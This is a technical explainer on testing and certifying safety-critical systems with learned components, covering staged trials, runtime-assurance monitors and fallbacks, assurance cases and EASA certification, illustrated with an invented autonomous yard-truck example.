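They also recommend recording the fidelity of each test, measuring how results at one level relate to those at another, combining tests with different degrees of access to the system's internals, and developing methods for pooling the results. They don't calculate a pooled failure rate. Their comparisons show why pooling is difficult. Blurring changes only the image quality, so it can help isolate one cause of error. A video game and war footage differ in many ways, and testers couldn't tell which difference changed the results.

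The Acquisition Innovation Research Center tried the supporting tools on a mock programme in which a Lego robot represented an unmanned vehicle that carries troops and cargo across a minefield. Its researchers linked the robot's design models, test plan and physical test results, then held a mock design review with officials from the Pentagon's test office. The exercise showed how a problem found in a test could lead to changes in the design and later tests, but not how well the tools would work given the size, secrecy or contracts of a real weapons programme.

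### The X-62A flight trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, took learned control from simulated dogfights to real flight using the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses for flight research. In August 2020, an agent from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulation. In December 2022, learned agents began to fly the X-62A against simulated opponents, with safety pilots on board who could take over. DARPA reported that there were no major problems but that some results differed from those in simulation. In September 2023, the aircraft flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres and then moving to offensive ones.

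In April 2024, DARPA reported that the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of them. The team could correct its software quickly between flights, which is one of the main benefits of staged testing.

The same changes make it hard to draw statistical conclusions, because the flights tested different versions of the software. Even if the software had never changed, 21 flights without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the probability of failure per flight was below 13%. The trials showed that learned software could control a fighter in close combat under supervision, but they can't establish how often it would fail without a safety pilot.

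### When the stages become a schedule

Staged testing protects people only if it stops some systems from advancing. Contracts, funding and publicity often depend on starting the next stage by a certain date, so managers have reasons to relax a criterion or explain away a failure. The programmes that Collins and Senechal criticise went through every stage in order, but still discovered serious problems too late to fix them.

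Repeated attempts also weaken a gate. A detector that misses exactly 1 person in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the test of 2,995 encounters. If its developers run the test five times, making small changes in between that don't help, the chance that it passes at least once rises to 23%.

Programmes may also hurry past a test stage because they don't trust it. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center spoke to people from three electronic-warfare programmes, all of which had moved or were moving their systems into flight tests. Some developers doubted that ground facilities could reproduce a realistic enough radio environment. The researchers agreed that flight was realistic enough, but said it would test the systems less rigorously than the facilities could. US law requires electronic-warfare systems to go through several kinds of test facility before initial production, but meeting that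 requirement doesn't ensure that the tests are realistic enough to be informative.

To avoid moving a system to the next stage just because the planned date has arrived, a programme can set the exit criteria, the number of trials and the consequences of failure before each stage begins. It should count every attempt and give the decision to advance to someone whose budget doesn't depend on the date. Testing run as a continuum can still have these gates. Teams can share data continuously while the decision to expose more people to the system stays separate.

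These rules deal with the pressure to move to the next stage, but the later stages still include few encounters. An independent assessor can refuse to change the criteria after a miss, but 400 encounters can't provide as much evidence as 300,000. Restricting early use is still worthwhile because it limits the harm from failures that the gates didn't catch. For example, at 2 metres per second the yard truck has a quarter of its full-speed kinetic energy.

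## Adding monitors and a fallback

Driving slowly limits the harm from failures that testing missed, and engineers can also add equipment that catches such failures while the truck is working. In runtime assurance, a learned function proposes an action and a monitor checks whether the action would keep the system safe. If it would not, a simpler function that engineers have already assured takes over. Suppose the yard truck's learned detector detects nobody and the driving software proposes to keep going. The monitor compares the scanner's distance reading with the truck's stopping distance, and if the truck would not stop in time, the fallback applies full braking.

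The same arrangement can protect a system from a person's mistakes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The method suits learned components because a monitor can work without information about how a neural network reached its output, just as this system worked without information about why the pilot had stopped flying.

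### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

In *ASTM F3269* (2021), Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998 and Sha discussed for aerospace in 2001. The architecture combines a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers safely test new controllers and update control software on working systems. Zheng and colleagues distinguish switching between controllers from shielding, which blocks or changes individual unsafe actions. A shield might cap the truck's speed near parked trailers but leave the learned software in charge.

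The aviation version is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards organisation ASTM. It adds an input manager, which checks incoming data before the monitor or the fallback uses them. It also defines two limits. The system is no longer safe beyond the outer limit, called the "predefined bounds", and the fallback takes over at the inner limit, the trigger threshold. The fallback may then bring the system back inside the threshold and return control, or keep it between the two limits. If the system crosses the outer limit, runtime assurance has failed.

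The monitor, switch and fallback need as much rigour as the learned function would have needed without them. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, if a failure of that function could be catastrophic, these parts must meet level A. They must therefore be simple enough for the usual methods to work. This arrangement lets developers improve the learned function after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

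ASTM also advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor learned function. The truck's failure budget shows why. If the detector missed 1 person in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the truck would rely on its scanner ten times as often, and the braking chain would fail ten times as often.

### When to switch

The monitor has to act before the danger becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines recoverable states as those from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. A common switching rule shrinks that set by the furthest the system could move before the next check.

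For the truck, this gives

switch if gap ≤ v × (t + Δ) + v² / (2b) + e

Here v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, Δ the time between checks, b the braking deceleration and e the largest error in the scanner's distance reading. The table uses the truck's usual figures, with a check every 0.1 seconds and an error of 0.2 metres (both invented).

| Situation | Distance at which the fallback must take over |
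|---|---|
| 2 metres per second, level ground | 2.4 metres |
| 4 metres per second, level ground | 6.6 metres |
| 4 metres per second, 3% downhill slope | 7.3 metres |
| 4 metres per second, level ground, delay of 0.8 seconds instead of 0.5 | 7.8 metres |

A fixed threshold of 7.8 metres would cover all four rows, but it would also stop a truck creeping towards a dock whenever someone stood that close. F3269 allows the threshold to change with conditions. The threshold should also stay below 8 metres, the distance by which the detector must report a person, or the fallback will brake for people whom the detector would have reported in time. With badly worn brakes on the slope, the threshold would be about 8.8 metres, which exceeds that limit.

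ASTM requires designers to count the full recovery time, from the sensor reading to the end of the manoeuvre, including the time to select and start the fallback. It also recommends preventing "chattering", in which control switches rapidly back and forth. The truck could avoid this by staying stopped until the path has been clear for several seconds.

The formula treats the person as standing still. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) handles moving traffic by calculating, during the drive, everywhere the vehicle and its opponents could reach. If those regions overlap, the fallback takes over.

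A weak fallback restricts the learned function, because control has to switch to it earlier. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this restriction for mobile robots by calculating the fallback's safe region from current conditions and choosing among several fallback controllers. They report that the system stayed safe when they injected faults. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace advance verification of the fallback with checks during operation. Even a neural network can then serve as the fallback, but safety depends on the checks.

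### Three kinds of monitor

The distance check is a limit on outputs. It tests only whether the truck's decision is physically safe, regardless of how it was reached, so engineers can derive the threshold from the laws of motion. But Zheng and colleagues point out that some safety properties depend on future behaviour or on states that no sensor measures, and that others take too long to check. The distance check also works only if the scanner detects the person.

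A second kind of monitor detects when the system leaves its operational design domain. It needs only simple rules where instruments can measure the conditions. For example, the truck could stop if a light meter reads less than 20 lux or its map is more than 24 hours old. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes such a monitor for runway detection, which checks the aircraft's position and attitude against a permitted approach path. The domain also requires clear daylight, but the monitor could not check that requirement because the images had no weather records.

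Where no instrument measures a condition, engineers have to train a classifier to recognise it, which makes the monitor a learned component too.

A detector for unfamiliar inputs compares each input with the training data. The runway study measures four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. It flags an image if any property is more extreme than in all but, for example, 1% of the training images. If each check flags 1% of normal images, the detector could flag up to 4%. At ten images a second, that would mean a false alarm as often as every 2.5 seconds. A truck would therefore have to wait for several flagged images in a row before reacting, which uses up stopping distance.

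Other detectors monitor the network's internal values. The runway study also uses one that records the values that accompany correct detections, draws boxes around groups of them, and raises an alarm when the values for a new detection fall outside every box. This can expose errors on familiar-looking images. But it only checks detections, so it can't raise an alarm when the network misses the runway entirely.

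A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs is only a rough guide to whether the network is wrong. The truck's network may correctly find a person beside a new type of trailer and then miss someone in an ordinary scene.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

Learned monitors produce a score, and engineers choose the score that triggers an alarm. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous inputs but also stops the system unnecessarily more often. The National Academies want monitors to catch essentially all departures from the operating domain with an acceptable rate of false alarms, and call this a challenge.

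Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance. Suppose the truck's monitor raises a false alarm in 0.5% of normal ten-minute periods, an invented figure. A truck working 4,000 hours a year would make 120 needless stops, three times its 40 encounters with people. Each stop risks a collision from behind, and staff who keep having to restart the truck may switch the monitor off.

Some of the most detailed results on a physical system come from Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*. Their monitor for a humanoid robot learns from simulation how the robot's sensor readings normally develop, including the readings from its joints. Fifty times a second, it calculates how improbable each new reading is. It raises an alarm if any reading is much less probable than the worst one in three one-minute calibration runs, or if the average over all readings is too improbable. A version that also checks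 each reading against fixed limits gave these results in 78 runs on the real robot:

| Monitor | Abnormal runs caught, out of 63 | False alarms in 15 normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT with fixed limits | 56 | 1 |
| RAPT alone | 54 | 1 |
| LSTM-VAE | 18 | 2 |
| Deep SVDD | 18 | 9 |
| Isolation Forest | 16 | 2 |

The best monitor still missed seven abnormal runs, or 11%. Because there were only 15 normal runs, its false-alarm rate could be from 0.2% to 32% per run at 95% confidence. In simulation, where Munn and colleagues could run thousands of trials, they set each monitor to allow false alarms in 0.5% of normal runs. At that setting, RAPT caught between 67% and 75% of the abnormal runs, depending on the task, and the best of the other monitors caught 30% to 44%.

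Detecting failures seems harder in a task that depends on camera images. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) includes tests on a real robot arm controlled by a model that turns images and instructions into movements. One standard method, which measures how far the model's internal values are from their usual range, had a balanced accuracy between 0.63 and 0.78. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores come from one robot's tasks, so they don't predict how such a monitor would perform on a truck, but a monitor this weak could not support a limit of 1 failure in 1,000.

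### What nobody can check before deployment

Engineers can test a detector for unfamiliar inputs by holding back some kinds of object from training and measuring how many of those objects it flags. They can repeat the test with more kinds in the training data to see how fast the detector improves. Suppose the truck's detector flags 95% of the prams, dogs and bicycles that its developers held back. That figure applies to other strange objects in the yard only if prams, dogs and bicycles are representative of them.

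The National Academies explain why a detector meant to flag unfamiliar objects may miss some of them. A network learns only the features that help with its training task. If new objects differ from familiar ones only in a feature that never varied during training, the network may represent both alike, and the detector will raise no alarm. For example, if everyone in the truck's training data is upright or crouching, the network may never learn to represent people lying down. It might then represent a mechanic on a wheeled board the same way as a familiar patch of shadow.

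According to Finding 3-7, the validity of learned components, particularly those that detect novelty or domain exit, rests on assumptions that "cannot be checked prior to deployment". The main assumption is that the training data varied in every important way in which unfamiliar or out-of-domain inputs will differ. Collecting more varied data makes this assumption more plausible but can't confirm it.

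Detecting when the system has left its domain is easier to test because engineers wrote the domain's limits. But the limits can be incomplete, as in the yard's list, which includes snow, rain and fog but not smoke from a burning tyre. The National Academies suggest that independent teams collect the test data.

These monitors can still be useful despite this finding, but designers should not enter a 95% detection rate on held-back examples in the failure budget as if it had been measured in the yard. A cautious designer would meet the budget without the unfamiliar-input detector and treat anything it catches as a bonus.

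### When fog blinds both sensors

The truck's budget depends on the scanner missing only 1 in 100 of the people the detector misses. But a common cause can make both sensors fail. Fog, for example, blurs the camera's image and scatters the scanner's laser light. The table shows what happens if the scanner misses 1 in 10 instead (all figures are invented).

| | Scanner misses 1 in 100 | Scanner misses 1 in 10 |
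|---|---|---|
| Budget for the braking chain, per encounter | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Budget for the detector, per encounter | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Encounters without a miss for 95% confidence | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Time to stage them at ten minutes each | 500 hours | 5,000 hours |

The detector now has to be ten times better, and showing that it is takes ten times as many trials.

Even rare fog can have this effect. Suppose fog affects 1 encounter in 100 and the two sensors fail independently within each kind of weather.

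| | Clear | Fog | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Detector misses the person | 0.05% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Scanner misses the person | 1% | 20% | 1.2% |
| Both miss the person | 0.0005% | 1% | 0.0105% |

Testing the two sensors separately would underestimate how often both miss the same person. The detector meets its original budget of 0.1%, and the scanner misses slightly more than 1 person in 100. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.0012%, close to the braking chain's budget of 0.001%, but both sensors miss the person about nine times as often as that, almost always in fog.

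Fog is outside the truck's domain, so a monitor should stop the truck before an encounter. If a visibility meter did this for 95% of the foggy encounters, the rate at which both sensors miss would fall just below 0.001%. The safety argument would then depend on the meter, which would need its own evidence. A single meter at the gate might not detect a bank of fog by the docks.

Other shared causes of failure include mud on both sensors and a common power supply, and any fallback that has to stop the truck can fail if the brakes do. A monitor trained on the same images as the detector may miss the same objects. Using sensors that work on different physical principles helps, but testers still need to stage encounters in artificial fog, spray and low sun and count how often both sensors miss the same object.

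### Testing the handover

Even when a monitor raises the alarm correctly, an accident can still happen if the handover fails. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends reporting missed alarms, failed handovers, how often the fallback was available, and unnecessary interventions. It also recommends deliberately causing delayed alerts, sensor faults, disabled monitors and unavailable fallbacks. For the truck, testers could unplug the scanner during a run. The truck should stop, because it has lost both its monitor and its protection against the detector's misses.

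### When no safe fallback exists

Stopping is a good fallback for a truck in a yard, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, and a truck that stops on a railway crossing creates a new hazard. Sometimes the only fallback is safe in some places but could kill people in others. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone project in which the fallback ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area. That is acceptable only because the drone flies over unpopulated land.

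For vision, there is often no simpler version of the learned function to fall back on. So if a runway detector fails, the fallback has to be a different action, such as abandoning the landing.

F3269 defines the system's coverage as the conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can handle it. Designers have to close any gaps in coverage or prohibit operation in those conditions. The truck has a gap beside parked trailers, where someone may step out too close for it to stop from full speed.

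F3269 allows a human to act as the fallback, and Nagarajan and colleagues note that test programmes for autonomous aircraft commonly rely on a safety pilot to take over. But a test pilot who expects trouble is much better placed to take over than someone supervising a system that almost always works. ASTM classes even a licensed pilot as an unassured function in its example of ground-collision avoidance, because pilots are occasionally disoriented or incapacitated.

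A supervisor could do little if the truck's detector missed someone. If the supervisor took 3 seconds to react, as Pai assumed for a pilot, the truck would travel 12 metres before braking and another 4 while stopping. The supervisor would therefore have to notice the danger from 16 metres away, twice the detector's deadline. No alarm would sound, because the detector would have reported nobody. At the budgeted rate, someone supervising one truck full-time would see a miss about once in 25 years, and few people could stay alert for that long with nothing to do. A remote supervisor who relied on the truck's camera would also be unable to see through the fog that caused the detector to fail.

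People are more useful as a fallback when they have minutes to act. After the truck has stopped itself, a supervisor can check whether anyone is behind it and whether the fog has cleared, then decide whether to restart it.

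## Writing and challenging the assurance case

The yard truck's developers now have a failure budget, dataset records, test results, a digital twin and a fallback. An assessor still has to judge whether all of this justifies letting the truck drive among people. An assurance case sets out the reasoning as a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and assumptions. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

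The practice spread after industrial disasters. In 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the public inquiry led to British regulations in 1992 on safety cases for offshore installations. Lord Cullen, who chaired the inquiry, wanted operators to use the cases to demonstrate safety to themselves as well as to the regulator.

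### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can turn out to be false, such as "the detector misses at most 1 person in 1,000". The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Context defines the claim's terms, and an assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it. Most safety arguments are inductive, so good evidence makes the claim likely but not certain.

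Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the most common way to draw such an argument. A GSN diagram starts with the main claim at the top and branches down to the evidence.

| GSN element | Usual shape | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | States a claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Explains how smaller claims support a larger one |
| Solution | Circle | Refers to a piece of evidence |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Defines terms and scope |
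| Assumption or justification | Oval marked A or J | States what the argument takes for granted, or why a step is reasonable |

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, builds an example safety case for an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Context elements define the pump by its design document and routine use by the user's guide. The strategy is to address each hazard in the hazard log, which gives three smaller claims, about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Engineers keep dividing claims until evidence can support each one directly.

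Hawkins also separates three kinds of argument. The risk argument covers only things that could directly cause or prevent a hazard. Confidence arguments explain why the evidence should be trusted, for example because competent people produced it. Operational arguments cover what has to continue during use, such as regular maintenance. When authors mix them together, readers struggle to find the reasons the risk is low.

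### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring learned components, provides a GSN template for each of its six stages. Developers fill in the details of their system, and the completed templates form the component's safety case.

| Stage | Takes in | Produces | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements |
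| 2. Requirements | Stage 1 requirements and descriptions | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, with validation results | The measurable requirements preserve the intent of the original ones |
| 3. Data | Measurable requirements | Data requirements; separate data for development, internal tests and verification | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough |
| 4. Learning | Requirements, development data, internal test data | A trained model, a log of design decisions, internal test results | The developers chose and trained the model suitably |
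| 5. Verification | Model, requirements, verification data | Results of tests and any formal verification | The model meets its requirements on data that its developers did not use |
| 6. Deployment | Model; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the target computer | A log of assumptions, integration test results | The component still meets its requirements inside the real system |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a detector for stop signs. In stage 1, they require it to find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, to report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. In stage 2, they translate all three requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score combines missed objects, false reports and badly placed boxes. But a detector that found 92% of signs, with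 no false reports and accurate boxes, would score about 0.92, so it would pass stage 2 while failing the 95% requirement. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to show that the chosen threshold satisfies the three original requirements, and an assessor should ask for evidence of this early.

In stage 5, they propose adding artificial fog to the test images until the detector no longer meets its requirement. If fog never gets that thick in normal operation, developers can then argue that the detector is robust. That argument needs measurements of real fog as well as tests of the detector.

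Other teams have applied AMLAS to software that recommends sepsis treatment, automatic braking for pedestrians and a wildfire alert system. These projects show that developers can use the method, but not that it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning and that developers need to combine it with guidance on the safety of the whole system.

### Cases for the whole system

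UL 4600, a standard that the American organisation UL first published in 2020, helps assessors judge the safety case for a complete autonomous product. It lists topics and pitfalls that the case has to address, including maintenance, interaction with people and the tools developers used, but it doesn't prescribe a design or a maximum failure rate. It also calls for independent assessment. For the yard truck, AMLAS would guide the developers in building the detector's case, and UL 4600 would help an assessor notice that nobody had considered, for example, how staff clean the camera. The standard still relies on the assessor's judgement, since a developer can write something under every heading without making a good argument.

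In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try to connect the component's case with the system's. BIG stands for balanced (considering safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy), integrated (joining the technical and social parts of the case) and grounded (building on established safety practice). The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, the York group behind the argument, says it brings together AMLAS and SACE, the group's guidance for complete autonomous systems.

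In the truck's assurance case, the detector's miss rate would support a larger claim that the truck drives safely in the yard. The argument for the miss rate and the argument for safe driving must rest on the same assumptions. If the detector's developers assumed working floodlights and the yard's operator switches them off to save money, the combined argument would fail even though each part could look sound on its own.

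### One branch of the yard truck's case

The table follows the hazard of hitting a person from the top claim to a test result. All the figures are invented.

| Element | Content | Supports |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | The truck is acceptably safe to move trailers in the customer's yard | |
| Context | The operational design domain; the limit set for each hazard | Claim 1 |
| Strategy | Deal with each hazard in the hazard log | Claim 1 |
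| Claim 2 | The truck strikes a person at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour | Claim 1 |
| Assumption A | Encounters occur once per 100 hours | Claim 2 |
| Claim 3 | The braking chain fails in at most 1 of 100,000 encounters | Claim 2 |
| Claim 4 | The detector fails to report a person by the 8-metre mark in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters | Claim 3 |
| Claim 5 | The scanner catches at least 99% of the people the detector misses | Claim 3 |
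| Assumption B | The truck never operates in fog | Claim 5 |
| Claim 6 | The truck stops before reaching a person whom either sensor has reported in time | Claim 3 |
| Test result | The latest frozen detector missed nobody in 3,000 staged encounters | Claim 4 |
| Simulation result | The truck stopped in time in all 10,000 runs of the twin | Claim 6 |

By the zero-failure rule, the test result supports claim 4 at 95% confidence if the encounters were independent and representative. A confidence argument would have to justify both conditions. Claim 5 has no evidence yet, which is shown in GSN by a small diamond under the goal.

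### Attacking the branch

A defeater is a reason why a claim may be false or why its support may be inadequate. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a recording of the truck hitting a dummy. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is correct and the claim is true.

An assessor might start by challenging assumption B. Fog is outside the truck's domain, but nothing in the case shows that the truck stops when fog arrives. As in the earlier fog example, the truck would need a visibility meter that stops it in at least 95% of foggy encounters. Showing this at 95% confidence would take 59 independent trials without a failure, including some with fog only beside the docks, and would turn assumption B into a claim supported by evidence.

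The assessor then finds that the developers staged all 3,000 encounters in their own test yard, which has pale concrete and even lighting. This weakens claim 4, because the customer's yard has dark asphalt and deep shadows between trailers. The developers could repeat the whole test in the customer's yard, or stage fewer encounters there and argue for how much the results from their own yard should count.

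Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example is open to a similar challenge. The detector is meant for British roads, but its images were taken in Germany with a different camera. They respond that the cameras are comparable and that developers must remove images of signs not used in Britain. But Germans drive on the right, so most signs would be on the opposite side of the image. An assessor could reasonably ask for a test on British roads.

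The simulation result has a different weakness. In 1,000 of the 10,000 runs, the truck pulled a heavy trailer on wet ground, and nobody had validated the twin for that combination. Those runs therefore do not support claim 6, and the other 9,000 cover different conditions. The developers could measure real stops with heavy trailers in the wet, or the operator could ban heavy loads in rain. If a real truck then overran its limit, the assessor would have a rebutting defeater.

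Hawkins gives developers five ways to respond to a challenge. They can show that it is wrong, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, add an operational argument, or monitor for the problem in use. One challenge in the pump example is that users might modify the device, and the developers answer with tests showing that it is tamper-proof. Another comes from reports of allergic reactions to the pump's material, a hazard missing from the log. Adding it to the log deals with that hazard, but the omission also suggests that the original search may have missed others.

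### How much confidence the case deserves

Listing defeaters gives assessors something specific to investigate. Hawkins recommends leaving resolved defeaters in the case so that later readers can see the reasoning. The share resolved doesn't work well as a score, though. A team that has resolved nine of its ten defeaters may have left fog off the list, and it could raise the share by adding trivial problems.

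Numerical schemes assign a degree of belief to each claim and then combine these degrees using a rule that heavily affects the result. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in each of four claims, all of which must be true.

| How the doubts are related | Confidence that all four claims are true |
|---|---|
| At most one claim can be false | 60% |
| The doubts are independent | 66% |
| All four claims are true or false together | 90% |

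Assessors rarely have data on how doubts about different parts of an argument are related. Averaging the confidence in each claim, as in the NAMAC reactor assessment, avoids the need for this data but can hide a failure. If three claims have 100% confidence and one has 0%, the average is 75%, even though the argument has failed.

Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found that the published schemes for quantifying confidence could give implausible results. Proponents had usually supported their schemes with an example that gave a plausible answer, instead of testing the schemes in experiments or on past cases. That is too little support for using the resulting confidence figures to decide whether a system goes into service.

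Rough calculations can still show where more evidence would help. Suppose a Bayesian analysis gives 95% confidence in claim 4 if the test yard is representative, and the assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that it is. The assessor can then justify at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% confidence. Adding more encounters in the same yard can't raise that figure above 80%, so the developers would do better to test in the customer's yard.

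### The Nimrod case and confirmation bias

Critics object that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. According to Hawkins, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson is probably the best-known critic of safety cases on this ground. The critics' strongest evidence comes from the loss of an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

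According to the Military Aviation Authority, the review concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank valve during air-to-air refuelling, then run back along the fuselage into a bay containing a hot air duct. The valve and the duct were both working as designed. Contractors had completed a safety case for the Nimrod by 2005, and several of its statements about this hazard were false.

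| What the authors of the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The bay had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only during engine start | Crews used it routinely throughout flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings had leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

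The contractor's reports left more than 30% of the hazards unclassified and 40% open. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says the fatal hazard was among those nobody had properly dealt with. The organisations involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a way to document what they already knew.

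This fits the charge of confirmation bias well. Another problem was that the manufacturers wrote the case without help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, few of whom knew it existed. A crew member could have corrected the statement about the duct immediately. One accident isn't enough evidence to separate the effect of bias from that of missing knowledge, or to show how often safety cases prevent accidents.

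Haddon-Cave also warns that GSN can encourage bias, because the diagram starts with the conclusion that the system is safe. He has seen charts several yards long and thinks their complexity gives false comfort. He still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. His review recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", writing them in-house and giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role.

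Independent review is the usual defence against bias, but it failed in the Nimrod case. Haddon-Cave complains that audits tend to check process rather than substance. Reviewers need the skill to challenge an argument and access to the system itself. The truck's assessor should look for the visibility meter on the truck, read the hazard log, and ask the yard's staff what happens on foggy mornings. The operator can still write the case in-house, since its staff can supply the facts and an outsider can judge the argument.

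Hawkins wants the search for counter-evidence to begin much earlier. Each time developers divide a claim into smaller ones, they must look for serious challenges before going further. Independent reviewers then examine the result. Starting early also lets developers change the design in response to a challenge. If the truck's developers had questioned the fog assumption before choosing the sensors, they might have picked one that works in fog.

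Hawkins demonstrates the method on a simplified pump but doesn't measure whether it reduces bias. The evidence for safety cases in general is also thin. *Safety Cases* still treats it as an open question how far, and in what circumstances, the methods meet their intended needs. Researchers could test part of this by planting known errors in several safety cases and counting how many the reviewers find with and without a structured search for defeaters.

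## Certification in aviation

The yard truck's operator could put the truck to work on an independent assessor's advice, but an aircraft maker also needs acceptance from an aviation authority, and usually from more than one, because its customers are in several countries. Neither EASA nor the FAA has yet adopted general rules for learned components, but both have described in some detail the evidence they want. Bezzecchi and colleagues call EASA's approach top-down because the agency writes guidance for everyone before it approves systems, and the FAA's bottom-up because that agency first settles the requirements on individual projects.

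### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA calls the work needed for a learned component "learning assurance". Under its definition, a developer has to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process so that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. The component must also work on inputs that were not in the training data (generalisation) and keep working when its inputs are disturbed (robustness).

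A wrong output is not necessarily an error in the learning process. The yard truck's detector could miss 1 person in 2,000 and still meet its requirement, which allows it to miss 1 in 1,000. But if test frames had leaked into the training data, the process would contain an error even if the detector passed every test.

EASA's guidance centers on the W-shaped process, which arranges this work as two joined Vs. The table shows how the truck's detector would go through this process if it were an aircraft part, using invented errors.

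| Part of the W | Work | Error that could occur |
|---|---|---|
| First way down | Write the component's requirements, collect the data, train the model | Nobody asks for images of people crouching in the dark |
| First way up | Check the data and the trained model against their requirements | Test and training frames come from the same encounters |
| Second way down | Convert the model and build it into the flight computer | The flight software shrinks images by a different formula |
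| Second way up | Test the converted model, then the complete system | The computer takes 0.8 seconds instead of 0.5 |

By the middle peak of the W, the developers have measured the trained model's performance on the training computer. If the flight version later does worse on the same images, the conversion must be the cause, so the developers don't need to search the training data.

### What an applicant has to show EASA

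EASA sets out its demands as numbered objectives. The table gives the main ones for data management (DM) and learning management (LM), as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise them.

| Objective | What the applicant must provide |
|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Requirements for the data's completeness, accuracy and labelling, and checks that the data meet them |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Suitable performance measures, and results on independent data that reflect operating conditions |
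| LM-03 | A record of the training hardware and software, which the applicant must also qualify if it wants credit for them |
| LM-04 | Numerical bounds on the model's performance on new inputs |
| LM-06 | A record of every change between the trained model and the flight version, with evidence that the changes do no harm |

The applicant chooses how to measure the completeness and representativeness of the data. EASA's MLEAP project found no single method that could measure either, so the applicant will need to use several and justify each. The applicant must also be able to trace each version of the model back through the training runs to the raw data.

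**Training tools.** Qualifying a tool means showing that engineers can rely on its output without checking it separately. That would be difficult for a large machine-learning library that changes every few months. EASA prefers applicants to rely on the training environment as little as possible, and the safety argument then depends on tests of the frozen model.

EASA (2026) takes a similar view of AI tools in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. A tool may not need qualification if engineers fully and independently verify its output. For example, engineers could use a language model to label images if they checked every label.

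**Generalisation.** With 4,000 independent test examples, the simple bound described earlier adds 1.9 percentage points to the measured error. That is too loose for the truck's detector but can work for Pai's taxiing aircraft, whose network has to find a No Entry sign in only 90% of images. If that network missed 5% of 4,000 independent test images (an invented result), its true miss rate would be at most 6.9% at 95% confidence, which is within the 10% allowed.

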